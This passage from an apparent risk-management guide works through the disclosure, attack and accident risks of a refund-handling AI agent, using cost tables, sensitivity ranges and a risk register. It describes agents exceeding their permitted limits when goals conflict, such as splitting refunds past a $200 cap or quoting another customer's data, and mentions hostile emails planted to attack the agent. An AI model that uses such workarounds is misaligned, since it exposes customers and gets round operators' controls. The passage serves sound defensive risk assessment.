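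The email restriction would stop the message to the courier, but the agent could still send one customer's details to another, and an attacker can become "the customer on the case" by opening a case. The company therefore also limits the agent to that customer's orders. The assessor guesses that a tenth of the original disclosure risk remains, through routes nobody has found.

| Cause | Expected yearly cost before controls | Expected yearly cost after controls |
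|---|---|---|
| Accident | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Attack | $480,000 | At most $10,000 |
| Out-of-scope disclosure | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $512,000 | At most $24,000 |

The accident figure stays the same because wrong refunds average $33 a day and rarely approach the cap. Accidents were about 2% of the original total but are now half of the remaining total, so the next improvement should probably be a check for duplicate refunds.

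### How uncertain the 1% is

NIST recommends sensitivity analysis, which means varying each assumption to see how much the result changes. The retailer can estimate its accident rate by checking past refunds, and it probably has some records of fraud. It has no comparable record for a $2 million disclosure. An annual probability between 0.1% and 10% seems reasonable, which puts the expected annual cost before the email restriction between $2,000 and $200,000.

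Surveys don't narrow the range much. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports on 418 respondents to a survey commissioned by Token Security. Nearly two-thirds had had an agent incident in the past year, and 61% of those had data exposure, which makes about 40% of all the organisations. If a company has $n$ agents, and each has the same independent chance $p$ of exposing data in a year, then

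$$1 - (1-p)^n = 0.40$$

This gives a $p$ of about 10% for a company with five agents, 1% with 50 agents and 0.1% with 500, so the survey result is compatible with the whole range. The survey also counts exposures of every size and cause, and most of them probably cost far less than $2 million.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that 21% of respondents put their most significant AI incident at $1 million or more. The figures are self-reported, and WitnessAI sells AI security, but they suggest a $2 million loss is plausible.

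An assessor who varies only the likelihood or only the loss will make the exposure range too narrow. In one of NIST's examples, a payroll system has a 50% to 70% chance of attack and a possible loss of $1.7 million to $2.4 million. NIST suggests an exposure range of $1.02 million to $1.44 million, which assumes a fixed likelihood of 60%. Varying both numbers gives $0.85 million to $1.68 million. For the refund agent, varying the loss from $1 million to $4 million would widen the range for disclosure to $1,000–$400,000.

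The uncertainty in the 1% figure matters more once the cap is in place. With no controls, varying that figure gives a total between $494,000 and $692,000, and the attack is the largest part throughout. With only the cap, the total ranges from $24,000 to $222,000, and disclosure makes up between 8% and 90% of it.

Even so, the company doesn't need a better estimate to decide on the email restriction. Suppose the restriction costs $1,000 a year to maintain and removes 90% of the disclosure risk. At the lowest estimate, it would still save $1,800 a year.

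A more expensive control would be harder to decide on. If a person spent one minute checking each of 100,000 outgoing emails, at $30 an hour, the checks would cost $50,000 a year. Even if they prevented every disclosure, they would pay for themselves only if the yearly chance of a disclosure was above 2.5%. That figure is well inside the range, so better information about the agent's behaviour could change the decision.

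### Repeating the assessment with an intent entry

The second assessment keeps the same causes, prices and controls. It adds a two-part entry that records where the agent's goal conflicts with its permitted means and how often the model exceeds its task in those cases.

Suppose the agent's instructions tell it to settle every complaint in one reply. The assessor looks for complaints that the agent can't settle that way and finds three kinds:

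- A customer is owed $350 for a broken lamp, but the agent can refund only $200 at a time. It could pay in two parts.
- A courier has lost a parcel, and the agent can't write to the courier. It could ask the customer to forward a message.
- A customer wants proof that a fault is common. The agent could quote another customer's complaint.

The company then writes 300 test complaints of these kinds and counts how often each model tries to get around a limit when it should have passed the case to a person. Model A does so 30 times and model B three times. Published tests could help the company choose which models to try, since OpenAI found a large difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra when their work environment denied them access. But the company's own test complaints are a better guide to this job. Zenity's finding that 53% of organisations have had agents exceed their intended permissions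 is much less useful here because it doesn't compare models or give a rate per task.

To turn the test result into a yearly chance of disclosure, the assessor needs two more numbers:

$$p \approx N \times w \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of such conflicts in a year, $w$ is the share in which the agent tries a workaround, and $d$ is the share of workarounds that would expose the customer file if nothing stopped them. With 500 conflicts a year and a $d$ of one in 5,000, the results are

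$$p_A \approx 500 \times 0.10 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} = 1\%$$

$$p_B \approx 500 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

The test measures only $w$, and not very precisely. Three workarounds in 300 tests are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 3%. The value of $d$ is a guess, because such disclosures are too rare for the company to count. If $d$ were one in 500, the chances would be 10% for model A and 1% for model B. The intent entry is good evidence that model B is safer than model A in this job, but it can't show that either is safe.

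The value of that evidence also depends on the controls. Without the email restriction, choosing model B would cut the expected disclosure cost from $20,000 to $2,000 a year, a saving of $18,000. With the restriction, the saving would be about $1,800. If model B cost $10,000 a year more to run, the company could justify it on disclosure risk alone only without the restriction.

| Decision | Without the intent entry | With the intent entry |
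|---|---|---|
| $5,000 cap | Keep it | Keep it |
| Email only to the customer on the case | Keep it | Keep it |
| Tests before launch | Ordinary requests, duplicates and hostile emails | The same, plus complaints that the agent can't settle within its limits |
| Choice of model | Price, error rate and resistance to attack | The same, plus the rate of workarounds |
| Monitoring | Refund totals and errors | The same, plus any new attempt after a refusal |
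| The agent's instructions | Settle every complaint in one reply | Settle it if the limits allow, and otherwise pass it to a person |

The cap stays at $5,000 because it protects mainly against attackers, whose campaigns don't depend on the agent's tendency to exceed its task.

The intent entry did help find a missing limit. The agent could get around the $200 limit by splitting a refund, so the payment system should apply the limit to the whole order. An assessor who asked how often the agent could repeat a payment would have found the same gap without considering intent.

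Reducing the entry to a score, such as 2 out of 5, would lose most of its value. The list of conflicts led to the new tests and instructions, and the workaround rates helped with the choice of model. A score would matter more for an agent that had to email couriers, banks and other outsiders. The company could not restrict that agent's email so tightly and would have to decide whether to pay someone to check every message.

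### A one-page register entry

A risk register is the company's list of known risks and what it is doing about them. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) provides a template with fields for the risk's description, likelihood, impact, exposure, response, cost of response, owner and status. The template has no field for intent, but organisations may add fields. A separate detail record can hold the assumptions and the date of the next assessment. For an agent, it is convenient to put the most important parts of the register and the detail record on one page.

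| Field | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Task | Settle refund requests from the retailer's own customers |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Causes, before controls | Accident: $12,000 a year. Attack: $480,000 a year. Out-of-scope disclosure: $20,000 a year, with a range of $2,000 to $200,000 and a single loss of $2 million |
| Limits | $200 per order; $5,000 in any 24 hours on refunds without a matching return; email only to the customer on the case; access only to that customer's orders |
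| Residual risk | At most $24,000 a year on these assumptions; a $2 million loss remains possible |
| Response | Reduce the risk with the limits and accept the rest |
| Evidence | A monthly check of 1,000 refunds; attempts to break each limit; planted hostile emails |
| Intent evidence | Known conflicts: refunds above $200, lost parcels and requests for proof. Model B tried a workaround in 3 of 300 tests |
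| Triggers for reassessment | A new model or version; a new tool, data source or recipient; a change in the agent's instructions or target; six or more errors in a monthly check; refunds near the cap on three days in a month; any workaround that succeeds |
| Next review | In three months, if nothing triggers one sooner |

The entry keeps the $2,000 for residual disclosure even though the company chose model B, because a lower figure would depend on a guess about $d$. It describes the disclosure by its effect and immediate cause, without labeling it purposeful or malicious.

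A register can cover only the agents the company knows about. In WitnessAI's survey, 70% of respondents were using or testing autonomous agents, but only 18% had formally listed all of them.

### When to reassess

Clinton warns that a register reviewed once a quarter can't govern systems that change faster than staff can document the risks. The three-month review is therefore a fallback, and the triggers are meant to prompt most reviews.

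A model upgrade should always trigger a reassessment, because an upgrade alone changed how Anthropic's incident-response agent behaved. Before the retailer switches models, it should rerun the tests with the 300 complaints and the hostile emails on the new model. The limits can stay in force meanwhile. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the retailer should ask to stay on a fixed version or to be warned of changes.

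Other triggers depend on thresholds. NIST recommends key risk indicators, measurements that show when a risk may be leaving its accepted range. At an error rate of 0.2%, a check of 1,000 refunds should find about two errors. Chance alone would produce six or more in only about one month in 60, so six errors are a good reason to investigate. The same checks let the company compare its estimates with what happened, a practice that NIST describes as common in finance but rare in cybersecurity.

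### What the business owner, CIO and CISO decide

An agent like this one works under its own account with no employee at the keyboard, so the company has to decide in advance who answers for it. Deloitte recommends that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, with a written record of who can approve, pause or restrict the system. For the refund agent, the division might be:

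| Role | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Business owner (head of customer service) | What the agent is for, what target it has, how much refund loss to accept, and whether it is worth running |
| CIO | Which model it uses, how the payment and mail systems enforce its limits, and when an upgrade goes live |
| CISO | Which tests it must pass, what staff monitor, and when to pause it or open an incident |

Companies often divide the work differently. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports a survey that asked 514 CISOs who was primarily accountable for AI governance:

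| Company's yearly revenue | CISO | CIO | No single executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 26% | 20% | 15% to 19% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 11% | 38% | 15% to 19% |
| $10 billion or more | 7% | 18% | 15% to 19% |

In the largest companies, the most common answer was a chief AI officer or head of AI, at 22%. Only 73 CISOs in that group answered, so the lead over the CIO is about three people. The question was about AI governance as a whole, so a company with a clear answer might still have no owner for its refund agent.

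Organisations also differ on whom they hold responsible when an agent does something unintended. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Of these, 28% said their organisation holds security or IT responsible, 25% said development or engineering, and 18% said the business or product owner. Another 15% were unsure.

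Making the business owner responsible for the outcome, as the register entry does, is therefore less common than making a technical team responsible, but it is the better choice for this agent. The head of customer service sets the target that creates the conflicts and benefits when refunds go out faster. A CISO who owned the outcome would have to answer for a refund policy that someone else controls. Deloitte advises that the CISO help set the controls without becoming the default owner of the business result.

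In a small company, one person may hold two of these roles. That can work if someone else accepts the residual risk, so that nobody both sets the limits and approves exceptions to them. BSI, the British standards body, reports that an owner's title matters less than whether the owner has the authority and resources to act across departments.

The head of customer service could probably accept $24,000 a year in expected losses but not a possible loss of $2 million. Whoever can accept a loss of that size, such as an executive risk committee, should make that decision. Clinton makes the same point about authority and wants revised risk scores sent directly to the people who can accept the risk.

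The three owners also need to agree on what happens when the agent tries to exceed its task. In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 38% of respondents require a person's approval for such an action, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block it automatically. For the refund agent, the mail system should block a message to a stranger, while a request to refund $350 can go to a clerk for approval.

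Suppose refund requests triple in January and the head of customer service wants to raise the cap to $15,000. Two attacks could then cost up to $30,000 a year instead of $10,000. She can accept the extra $20,000 if it comes out of her budget, but the CISO should first confirm that the alarm still works at the new level. The CIO should set the higher cap to expire at the end of the month.
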